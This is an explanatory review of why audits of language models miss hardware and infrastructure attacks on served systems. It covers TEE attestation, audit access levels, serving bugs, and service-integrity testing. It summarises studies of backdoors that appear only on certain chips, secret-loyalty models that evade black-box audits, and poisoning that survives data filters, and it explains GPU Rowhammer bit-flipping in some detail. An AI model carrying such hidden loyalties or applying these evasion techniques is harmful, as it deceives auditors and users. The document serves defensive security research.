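# Hardware attacks and conventional cyberattacks on deployed language models, and why model audits do not cover them

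## What a deployed model runs on, and what an audit examines

A large language model consists of weights, which are learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine which words follow from a given text. The weights need hardware and software to run. To offer a model to the public, a company loads them onto servers with specialised chips, adds written instructions and software that queues requests and returns answers, and connects all of it to a network. Users interact with this whole system, called the served system.

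Attackers can target any of the parts. Model-level attacks work through the model's inputs or its training. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the model's refusals; prompt injection, which places instructions in a document that the model will process; and data poisoning, which slips harmful examples into the training data. A hardware attack exploits physical properties of chips, memory or wiring to read or change data. A conventional cyberattack breaks in by common means such as software flaws, stolen credentials, tampered components or misused access. Hardware attacks and conventional cyberattacks can change a model's answers or expose its users' questions without any hostile prompt.

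Developers and outside examiners check language models largely through model-level audits. In these audits, they examine the model's behaviour by prompting it, or its internals by inspecting the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values computed as the model processes text. Even a thorough audit of this kind can leave the servers, software and network around the model unexamined.

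### The path of one request

When a lawyer types a question about a client's contract into an AI assistant, the question is plain text on her laptop, and malicious software there can read or alter it. The app then encrypts the text and sends it over the internet. Someone monitoring the connection, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, cannot read the text but can see the size and timing of the encrypted packets and can block them.

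The provider's gateway is at the other end. *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 security studies by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes it as the layer that identifies the caller, enforces limits and content policies, and bills by the token, the word fragment that models read and produce. The provider ordinarily decrypts the question at about this point. An intruder here can read and rewrite every customer's traffic, and an outsider with a stolen access key can send requests at the key owner's expense. Some requests also pass through a reseller or routing platform, which can read the same text and forward the question to a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. According to the review, the customer cannot verify which model answers without an added mechanism for doing so.

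Before the question reaches the model, software adds other text around it. The system prompt comes first and contains the application developer's standing instructions, in ordinary language, for how the model should behave. Earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool output may follow. If a separate firm built the assistant on a provider's model, that firm's servers assemble the text before it reaches the provider's gateway. Anyone who can read the stored system prompt learns how the product works, and anyone who can edit it can change the answers all users get without altering the model's weights. The model receives all this text as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page.

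The bundle goes to the inference server, the software that loads the model, schedules requests and returns the output. To save computation, the server processes tokens from different customers in one batch. It also stores intermediate results in a key-value cache (KV cache), so that it can reuse them when a new request has the same opening as an earlier one. An intruder who controls this server can read prompts and answers, swap the model for another, or shut the service down. Another customer can test a guess about someone else's prompt without breaking in, because a request with a cached opening gets a faster response. In a study summarised by Zhou and colleagues, Gu and colleagues examined 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024. They detected prompt caching at eight, and seven of those shared the cache across users.

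The calculation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. The weights typically come from storage, pass through the server's main memory and cross a connection called PCIe into the GPU's own memory, where they stay while the model is in service. An attacker with access to that memory could steal the model by reading the weights, or alter them and possibly change every later answer. However, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on the software and hardware of AI systems, note that many large models tolerate bit flips (changes of one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or back), especially in their early layers. They add that an attacker can instead cause a wrong answer by flipping bits in the user's query.

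The answer returns token by token along the same route, and an intruder who can read or alter the question at some point on that route can usually do the same to the answer. If the assistant can use tools, its output may cause other software to send an e-mail or run a program, so an intruder who alters the output can also change what that software does.

Some parties see most of this traffic without attacking anyone. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private model serving, points out that a provider that controls its own infrastructure can read all inference data in plain text. If the provider instead rents virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) from a cloud company, that company can inspect their memory. What an attacker can do therefore depends heavily on whose access they gain. Banerjee and colleagues rank the types of access from weakest to strongest: remote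 access through the public interface, privileged software access (such as an administrator's rights on the server), access to hardware measurements from a program on the same machine, and physical access to the device.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify the harm from an attack by which of three aims it defeats. Confidentiality means that private information stays private, and it fails if a stranger obtains the lawyer's question about her client. Integrity means that data stay unaltered, and an intruder violates it by editing the system prompt so that the assistant plays down the risks in one company's contracts. Availability means that the system stays usable, and it fails for every customer at once if an attacker crashes the inference server.

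*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "privacy" where security engineers use "confidentiality". It applies the word both to the theft of weights and to training data that leak through a model's answers.

For a paying customer, integrity also means that the model which answers is the model that the provider promised. Zhou and colleagues call this service integrity and express it as two conditions that must hold for every request x:

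D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

M is the model in the contract, S is whatever actually produces the answers, and D measures the distance between the probabilities that the two assign to possible answers. The allowance ε covers harmless numerical differences between chips and batches. The right-hand condition requires the charge c to equal the published price π for the τ(x) tokens that the service actually consumed. A customer cannot tell from a single answer whether either condition holds, but can test the left-hand one with a large sample. Gao and colleagues did this in mid-2024 for four of Meta's Llama models at nine providers, in an audit that Zhou and colleagues report. Of 31 endpoints (points of access to a hosted model), 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights that Meta had released. The test does not identify the cause of a difference. It also needs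 public weights as a reference. If the model is secret, a customer can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Encryption protects the lawyer's question on the network and the weights on disk, but the multiplication needs both in readable form. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but remain far too slow. Zhou and colleagues cite the first such test on a model with seven billion weights, which took about five minutes per token.

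A practical substitute is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists three properties of a TEE. The operating system cannot read its memory, debugging features are off, and the hardware can issue an attestation, which is a signed statement about which software is running. To produce an attestation, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party compares the fingerprint with the expected one before trusting the machine. In the white paper's reference design, the model's weights are stored encrypted, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only to an environment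 with a valid attestation. The user's device can also encrypt a prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. In a simpler arrangement, the provider decrypts the prompt before passing it to the TEE, which protects the weights but leaves the prompt readable outside the TEE.

How much of the path this covers depends on the hardware generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 GPU encrypts traffic with the main processor but leaves its own memory and its links to other GPUs unencrypted. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, closes both gaps. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection for prompts, caches, generated tokens and weights throughout, including on the links between GPUs. But on a Blackwell server with several GPUs, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), customers cannot yet use attestation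 to check the program that manages the links between the chips or the routing tables that direct traffic over them.

Attestation also shows only which software is running, and that software may itself be harmful. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment, where engineers turn source code into a finished program, an "extremely fruitful target". An attacker who tampers with the build can get malicious code into the place where weights and prompts are held decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and compare the results. Zhou and colleagues note that customers can neither switch on a TEE nor verify its attestation unless the provider gives them access.

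### What auditors examine

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing audits into three kinds. A governance audit examines the company's management structures, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before its release. An application audit examines a product that someone has built on the model, including whether its purpose is lawful and how it affects people, and continues after launch. The three are meant to work together, with the findings of one audit informing the next.

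For the model audit Mökander and colleagues name four characteristics, as examples that others may add to:

- Performance is how well the model does on various tasks. Auditors measure it with benchmarks, standard sets of problems such as SuperGLUE and BIG-bench.
- Robustness is how the model reacts to unexpected prompts, including adversarial ones.
- Information security is how difficult it is to extract training data from the model.
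- Truthfulness is how well the model separates the real world from merely possible ones. One test, TruthfulQA, puts 817 questions from 38 fields and yields a percentage score.

"Information security" here has a much narrower meaning than in a computer department. It refers to the risk that a model may have memorised parts of its training data, so that someone questioning it could recover names or social security numbers. Auditors can estimate this risk with a metric called exposure, which measures how far a model has unintentionally memorised rare sequences. None of this covers server security, so a model could score perfectly on exposure even if its weights were stored on an unprotected disk.

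A governance audit has the best chance of finding that disk, because its auditors get privileged access to facilities, documents and staff. Mökander and colleagues trace this kind of audit partly to the governance of IT departments. At a minimum, they want it to review the management structures, create a documentary trail of the model's development and map responsibilities. An auditor could add a test of the servers, but their list does not include one. Application audits need much less access, often just the ability to send inputs and observe outputs.

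Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by how much the auditor gets to see.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each token | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
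| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients (how the output shifts with small changes) and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms, a search for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Scrutiny of methods and data, better-aimed tests |

They add an intermediate form, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. This addresses developers' fear that an audit could leak the model. In the table above, "white-box" means access to the model's internals, but Mökander and colleagues use "white-box auditing" for the access to documents and staff that a governance audit requires.

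Only outside-the-box access extends beyond the model to the system around it, and an auditor learns less from written deployment details than from inspecting the machines. At the start of 2024, as far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information, developers of leading proprietary models had given outside auditors black-box access and little more than summary documents. An audit with "system" in its title may still assess only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits that look at how the components of an AI system fit together. It identifies 33 different qualities that auditors set out to assess, and reports that most of the performance evaluations examined the model. One audit claimed to cover AI systems for classifying melanoma but measured only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model detects.

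### Where one class of attack ends and another begins

The research literature makes a similar division. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many AI systems are open both to attacks on machine learning and to attacks on the platforms that run it, but they cover only the first kind and leave the second to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Banerjee and colleagues, who start from the systems side, distinguish algorithmic attacks from system attacks. Algorithmic attacks use only a model's inputs and outputs, in training or in service, and work wherever the model runs, while system attacks exploit the software or hardware of a deployment. Research also concentrates on model behaviour. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2 per cent dealt mainly with whether a model follows its rules, which includes jailbreaks and prompt injection, while 13.3 per cent dealt mainly with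 service integrity, availability or accountability. The true imbalance may be larger, because the reviewers only sampled the work on model behaviour but tried to collect everything on the neglected topics.

Real cases are easier to classify if one asks separately how the attacker got in and what the attacker then changed. Often both answers put the case in the same category. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a case from late 2022 in which attackers uploaded a package named torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, had a genuine component with the same name, and the standard installer preferred the attackers' version. The package collected usernames, system settings and files from the victims' machines. This was a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack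 on a component that the victim then installs in good faith, and both the entry and what followed were conventional cyberattack.

Some attacks use conventional means to get a model-level result, as when an intruder breaks into a company's storage and plants poisoned examples in its training data. Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue that cyberattackers can reach the same goals as the mathematical attacks in the academic literature, and often more practically, provided they already have access. Their argument depends heavily on that condition, since getting in is the hard part of a break-in. Poisoning does not always require a break-in. Zhou and colleagues mention that an attacker can buy expired web domains that a training set's index still points to and fill them with new content.

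A prompt can also lead to a conventional breach. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software. The flaw allowed a component for solving math problems to execute arbitrary code. Banerjee and colleagues give an illustrative example of a longer attack, in which a prompt injection triggers a bug in a software library. The bug causes rapid, repeated access to memory next to the weights, which flips bits in the weights themselves, an effect known as Rowhammer. The model then gives wrong answers to people who never saw the prompt.

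Whether an audit can detect a mixed attack depends on the attack's timing as well as its type. If an intruder poisons the data before training, the damage is in the weights the auditor receives, so the auditor has a chance of finding it. That chance may be slim with black-box access, which Casper and colleagues describe as unreliable for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present). If the intruder alters the weights on the server after the audit, the server runs different weights from those the auditor examined.

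## Why a passed audit does not cover the served system

An auditor who finishes testing a model on Monday knows how it behaved up to Monday, on the machines that ran the tests. A customer who asks a question on Friday gets an answer from the weights, instructions, software and chips that the provider is using on Friday. The audit result applies to that customer only if the two systems behave alike. In steps, the argument is:

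1. An audit is a sample. Auditors put a limited number of inputs to one model, over a limited period, on particular machines.
2. Users receive the output of the served system, which has many parts besides the model.
3. A finding about the audited model therefore holds for users only if the served system gives the same answers, or nearly the same ones.

Testing the model more thoroughly before release cannot settle whether it does.

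### When a result carries over

The service-integrity condition of Zhou and colleagues works equally well with the audited model, written M*, in place of the model in the customer's contract:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε  for every x in X

X is the workload, the set of all requests x that the comparison should cover. As before, S is the system that actually replies, D is the distance between the two distributions of answers, and ε is the largest distance the parties tolerate. The answers include the hidden reasoning that some models write before the visible text.

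One common choice for D is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of answers. With this choice, a rate measured in the audit can differ by at most ε in the served system. If auditors find that a model gives dangerous instructions in 2 per cent of its answers to a certain request, and ε is 1 per cent, the served system gives them in at most 3 per cent. If nobody has checked the distance, the audit result puts no bound on the served system's rate.

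The condition is hard to check because it must hold for every x. An intruder could change only the answers about one company's contracts, and auditors who try a few thousand requests may never ask about that company.

Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity also requires that the files a service loads run no code beyond the declared computation. A model file can break this rule even if the model answers every question correctly. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a public library of models and data, that found 91 models and nine dataset scripts containing malicious code that ran when loaded.

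Only seven of the 120 studies in the review deal with service integrity. Twenty of the 50 defences aim to protect customers from the provider, but only two of the 70 attack and measurement studies examine providers that misreport what they serve. Seven studies cover more than one layer of a service, and none tests how protections at different layers work together.

### How many queries an auditor would need

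Suppose that auditors can query the live service, and that a fraction p of all requests reaches a machine that an attacker has tampered with. One query avoids that machine with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, n of them all avoid it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1 per cent and n = 1,000, the chance that no query reaches the tampered machine is about 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once, the auditors need about 3/p queries, here 3,000. That number is practical, but the calculation assumes that the machine misbehaves every time and that the auditors recognise the misbehaviour. If the machine misbehaves on only a fraction q of requests, pq replaces p. The table shows how quickly the odds worsen.

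| Situation | Chance that 1,000 queries find nothing | Queries for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of requests reach a machine that always misbehaves | 37% | about 3,000 |
| The same machine misbehaves on 1% of requests | 99% | about 300,000 |
| The machine always misbehaves, but the service sends all of an auditor's queries to one randomly chosen machine | 99.9% | no number is enough |
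| The attacker changes the system after the audit, or changes machines that the auditors' queries never reach | 100% | no number is enough |

In the last row, p is zero for the auditors regardless of its value for users, so (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 for every n.

When p is small, the service-integrity condition can also hold despite a tampered machine. If S stands for the whole fleet of servers, a share p of its answers comes from the tampered machine and a share 1 − p from the genuine model. The total variation distance between the fleet's distribution of answers and the genuine model's is therefore at most p. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a service could pass while one request in a hundred got an answer chosen by the attacker. To exclude this, the condition would have to hold for each machine separately.

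### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

A served system can behave differently from its underlying model even without an attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September. Users began to complain in early August.

The software developer Simon Willison copied Anthropic's status notice at the time in *Anthropic status* (2025). According to the notice, one bug affected a small percentage of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of models affected by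 the second bug. Anthropic had also reported earlier serving bugs that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the routing error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. It places the bugs in the infrastructure, the routing logic and the compilation pipeline, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. The same weights would presumably have produced normal answers on a correctly configured server.

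With 16 per cent of requests affected, the chance that 20 random requests would all be unaffected is about 3 per cent. An auditor who tested the service in that hour would almost certainly have received an affected answer, but might not have recognised it, because a slightly worse answer looks like the ordinary mistakes language models make. The Decoder reports that even Anthropic, with full access to its own servers, conceded that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would choose an effect less conspicuous than odd characters in the output.

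### Backdoors that appear only on certain chips

Identical weights can give different answers on different chips. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. GPU models differ in how they group those additions. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculation whose exact result is 1, for which Nvidia's A100 returned 0.99999994 and its H100 returned 0.99999905.

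Such differences rarely change what a model outputs, but Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker can make them change the output for a chosen input. In their scenario, the victim develops on one kind of chip and serves users on another. The attacker supplies the victim with a manipulated model, for instance through a public library. The attacker first adjusts the weights until the model scores two answers to the chosen input almost equally, then searches for tiny further changes that shift the rounding errors. One method reorders the weights in a way that would make no difference in exact arithmetic. The search ends when the model gives different answers on the two chips.

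Möller and colleagues tried this on three image classifiers and five Nvidia GPU configurations, with 100 attempts for each pair of configurations. For almost every pair, they succeeded in about 94 per cent of attempts or more. The exception was a pair of configurations of the same chip, which ran one of the classifiers identically, bit for bit, leaving no difference to exploit. The manipulated models kept a median of 99.8 per cent of their original performance. The researchers also tried to make only one configuration err while the others stayed correct, and succeeded in 64 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the chip and the classifier. When they planted several such errors in one model, the success rate stayed above 50 per cent for up to four chosen inputs, but the method became ineffective beyond that.

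An auditor who tests this model on the development chips has the same weights that run in production, and a digital fingerprint of the file would match. Even if the auditor happened to try the attacker's chosen input, the model would classify it correctly. The only hint of a problem would be an unusually small gap between the scores of two answers.

Some ordinary variations in how a service runs weaken the attack but do not reliably stop it. When Möller and colleagues processed several inputs in one batch, the backdoor worked almost every time in some set-ups and almost never in others. When they ran the models at mixed numerical precision, between 10 and 25 per cent of the backdoors survived, depending on the classifier. Further training on clean data worked best, with at most 6 per cent surviving after a single step. But this retraining has to happen before the audit, because otherwise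 the developer is serving a model that the auditors did not test.

The experiments covered image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A language model also chooses each token from a set of candidates, so a similar manipulation is conceivable. The study did not test this, and language models usually process requests in shared batches, which might disrupt the manipulation.

### When a break-in implants the behaviour

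Attacks on the surrounding system can also produce the hidden behaviour that model auditors look for. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts the routes by the access they require. An outsider can publish poisoned text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, but cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters. Later stages use smaller, mostly private datasets, so poisoning them usually takes inside access, and an intruder who has it can also study the filters. In what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack, the intruder trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the genuine weights with it.

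They are especially concerned about secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a simple form of this and tested whether auditors could find it. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one particular politician. The models were meant to do this only with users who already held matching extreme views, and to behave as normal assistants with everyone else.

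The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations when the user did not hold such views, and in at most 1 per cent when the conversation concerned a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits that assumed different amounts of prior knowledge. In one set they used five fixed techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalty and writing the first words of its answer for it. They collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which kind of user triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name as well, the best technique exposed the behaviour in 17 per cent of responses from one model,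 but many combinations still exposed nothing.

The researchers also used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model holds probing conversations with another. Its scores for the manipulated models stayed close to those for untouched models until the auditors knew both the politician and the trigger. Even then, a manual count found the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three manipulated models, but loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations with the smallest untouched model. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a loyal-looking answer that someone has tampered with the model.

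Thirty responses are a small sample: a behaviour that appeared in one response in ten would be absent from 30 independent responses about 4 per cent of the time, so a single zero rules out only fairly common behaviour. But the zeros recurred across all techniques and models, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, and they cite earlier work in which simple measurements of a model's activations exposed backdoors.

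They had more success with the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had a language model rate how concerning samples of the mixture were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned; at 3.125 per cent, one of the three highest-rated was. These counts are tiny, but one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. A developer who keeps the training data therefore has a better chance of detecting the poisoning than an outside auditor who receives only the model.

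A subtler attack removes much of that advantage. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer in which keyword filters or a judge model detected a reference to the target. The remaining answers looked like training data for brevity. One explained what an API is with the words "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these data still acquired the preference, including models from a different company than the teacher's.

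Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the training data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on the UK data and then answered 50 questions about its favourite things. It named the UK in 50 per cent of its answers when the researchers had removed a random tenth of the data as a control, 56 per cent when a judge model that knew the exact method and target had filtered the data, and 44 per cent when another model had reworded every answer in the data. The same judge model and a word-frequency filter had caught all the samples of an ordinary backdoor.

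Their audits of the finished models gave mixed results. When they asked the models directly about their preferences, a judge model concluded that "something is off" in every evaluation of the openly biased models, but also in 30 per cent of evaluations of an untouched model, so that verdict alone would be weak evidence of bias. Petri barely distinguished the openly biased models from the untouched one. The researchers also made a version that favoured Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Direct questions were much less effective on that version.

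In this case the attacker needs to control a large part of a dataset. The main experiments used entirely poisoned data, and the triggered version used data that were half poisoned. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas earlier work on conventional backdoors had found that a small absolute number of documents was enough. Someone who plants a few pages on the web would probably achieve nothing this way, but an intruder who can replace a company's fine-tuning dataset could succeed, as could a corrupt supplier of such data. Access controls on the company's storage would then do more to prevent the hidden preference than questioning the model again.

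### Infrastructure security and audits as separate layers

Banerjee and Aarne therefore treat infrastructure security and model auditing as complements. In their scheme, infrastructure security keeps intruders away from weights, training data and filters. Data auditing checks for poisoned data before training, and model auditing checks the finished model for damage. AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a model that may be compromised, limits the harm if the other three fail. They consider all four underdeveloped, and think black-box evaluation alone is unlikely to uncover backdoors or sophisticated secret loyalties.

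To address the gap left by a pre-release audit, they recommend periodic checks that the model in service matches a stored fingerprint, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also recommend that more than one person authorise each deployment, and that an independent check confirm the deployed model is the approved one.

Their example of an altered system prompt shows why checking one layer is not enough. Suppose a model contains a backdoor triggered by a secret password, and an intruder later adds the password to the system prompt. Auditors who tested the model without the password saw nothing wrong, and a fingerprint of the weights still matches because the intruder changed only the prompt. Only someone who also checks the system prompt has a chance of noticing.

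Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to the weights as a lower priority because they are easy to detect. Deleted weights show up as zeros, and random noise makes the model's error jump suddenly compared with saved versions. This holds for crude damage during training. But a small, well-aimed change to the copy in a running server's memory leaves every saved version intact, and a fingerprint of the file on disk does not check the copy in memory.

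### Testing the live service

Auditors could respond to all this by testing the service that customers actually use. Gao and colleagues did so in their survey of Llama providers, with a method called model equality testing. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference copy of the public weights, and computes a statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

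MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers from the service, b and b′ are two answers from the reference copy, k is a score for the similarity of two texts, and E denotes an average over many pairs. If the service and the reference copy have the same distribution of answers, two answers from different sources are on average as similar as two from the same source, and the result is zero apart from chance variation. If the service runs a different model, answers from the same source tend to be more similar than answers from different sources, and the result rises.

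Zhou and colleagues report that the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent across a range of distortions, with an average of only ten samples per prompt. Power is the probability that a test flags a distortion that is present, so in the median case the test missed it about 23 per cent of the time. The test is the only defence of service integrity in the review that customers can run without the provider's help.

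The test compares overall distributions, so it works well for finding a provider that has swapped the model for all customers. It is poorly suited to finding one tampered machine among a thousand, because that machine shifts the overall distribution by at most 0.1 per cent. A dishonest provider that recognises the test prompts could also send them to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues, whose study Zhou and colleagues summarise, examined how providers can substitute cheaper or compressed models and found that tests based on answers need many queries. Tests based on token probabilities are hampered by the same rounding differences between machines that Möller and colleagues exploited.

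With a closed model such as Claude or GPT, comparing the service's current answers with its earlier ones may reveal a change, but it does not show whether the service was running the audited model in the first place.

Providers could supply stronger evidence themselves. With TOPLOC, a provider publishes compact fingerprints of the activations behind an answer. A verifier can use them to detect a change in the model, the prompt or the numerical precision while allowing for harmless rounding differences. zkLLM produces a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a chat service. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found no requirement that customers be able to verify which model processed a request.

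### Binding an audit to the hardware

Trusted execution environments can tie an audit result to the system that later answers users. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for this. The auditor sends the environment an encrypted test program and questions, and the model's provider sends the encrypted weights. Neither party sees the other's secrets. The environment runs the test and issues a signed statement that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. The parties publish the statement in a public log.

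When a user later opens a session, a protected environment loads the model, compares its fingerprint with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, its audit result, the prompt and the response. The user does not have to take the provider's word that this is the audited model. The protocol would catch a later swap of the weights, as well as honest mistakes such as deploying the wrong version.

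Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed, eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their protected environment could not run on a GPU, so the system produced only 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on an ordinary processor without protection and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU cost matches the unprotected processor. At the same prices, the protected version costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold with GPUs that support protected computing.

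Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. This matters because the protocol lets a provider have a compressed model audited and then serve the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model derives from it. The protocol treats the audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation. That may be reasonable for an honest provider, but Möller and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which a backdoor appears only after compression. A backdoor that instead disappeared on compression would pass the audit and reach users.

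A signed statement proves that a particular test gave a particular result on a particular model, but not that the test was a good one. The black-box audits that missed the secret loyalties studied by Lamerton and Roger would also have missed them inside a protected environment, and the false clean result would then have come with cryptographic proof that the audit had produced it.

The protocol also depends on the hardware's maker, which is Amazon in the prototype. An attacker who extracts the key that signs the statements, as researchers did in the TEE.fail attack, can forge them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which one to trust. But the weights and the test questions would then sit in several environments, and a flaw in any one of them would leak both. The environment compares fingerprints when it loads the weights,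 then relies on the hardware to keep the weights unchanged in memory.

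## Flipping bits in graphics-card memory: GPUHammer and GPUBreach

Even if a server loads the right weights, an attacker can later flip bits in them with Rowhammer, an attack that rapidly and repeatedly accesses nearby memory. Researchers have studied this attack on ordinary processors for more than a decade. In 2025, a team at the University of Toronto showed that it also works on a graphics card.

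### How reading one row of memory disturbs the next

Graphics cards and ordinary computers both use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form rows, and many rows form a bank. To read a single bit, the chip must activate the whole row, which means copying it into a buffer. Each activation makes a little charge leak in the neighbouring rows. This is normally harmless because the memory refreshes the charge in every row many times a second. But if a program activates the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a capacitor in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge for its bit to flip. The program only needs permission to read its own rows, even though the neighbouring row may belong to another user.

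As manufacturers pack capacitors more tightly, it takes fewer activations to flip a bit. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites thresholds of 139,000 activations for DDR3, an older generation of processor memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4.

Graphics memory was harder to attack than processor memory. Nvidia does not disclose which addresses belong to which row and bank, so an attacker does not know which addresses to read. A read takes about 300 nanoseconds on a GPU, against about 60 on an ordinary processor, and the card that the Toronto team attacked refreshes its memory every 23 milliseconds, more often than processor memory does. The memory chips also seem to contain a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. To get past such a defence, an attacker has to read many rows in turn, and a simple attack program that does this activated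 each row fewer than 7,000 times.

Lin and colleagues worked out the memory layout by timing, since two reads take longer when they need different rows of the same bank. They raised the number of activations almost sevenfold by issuing reads from many parallel threads, which GPUs are designed to run. To get past the built-in defence, they read more rows than it could track. The most vulnerable bit flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row.

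### How much damage one bit can do

Many models store each weight in 16-bit floating point (FP16), a format similar to scientific notation. One bit holds the sign s, five bits hold the exponent e, and ten bits hold the fraction f. For ordinary values, the number is:

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

The exponent sets the scale of the number and the fraction fills in the detail. The effect of a bit flip therefore depends almost entirely on its position, as the weight 0.5 shows:

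| Change | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Last fraction bit flips | 0 | 01110 | 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
| Sign bit flips | 1 | 01110 | 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit flips | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

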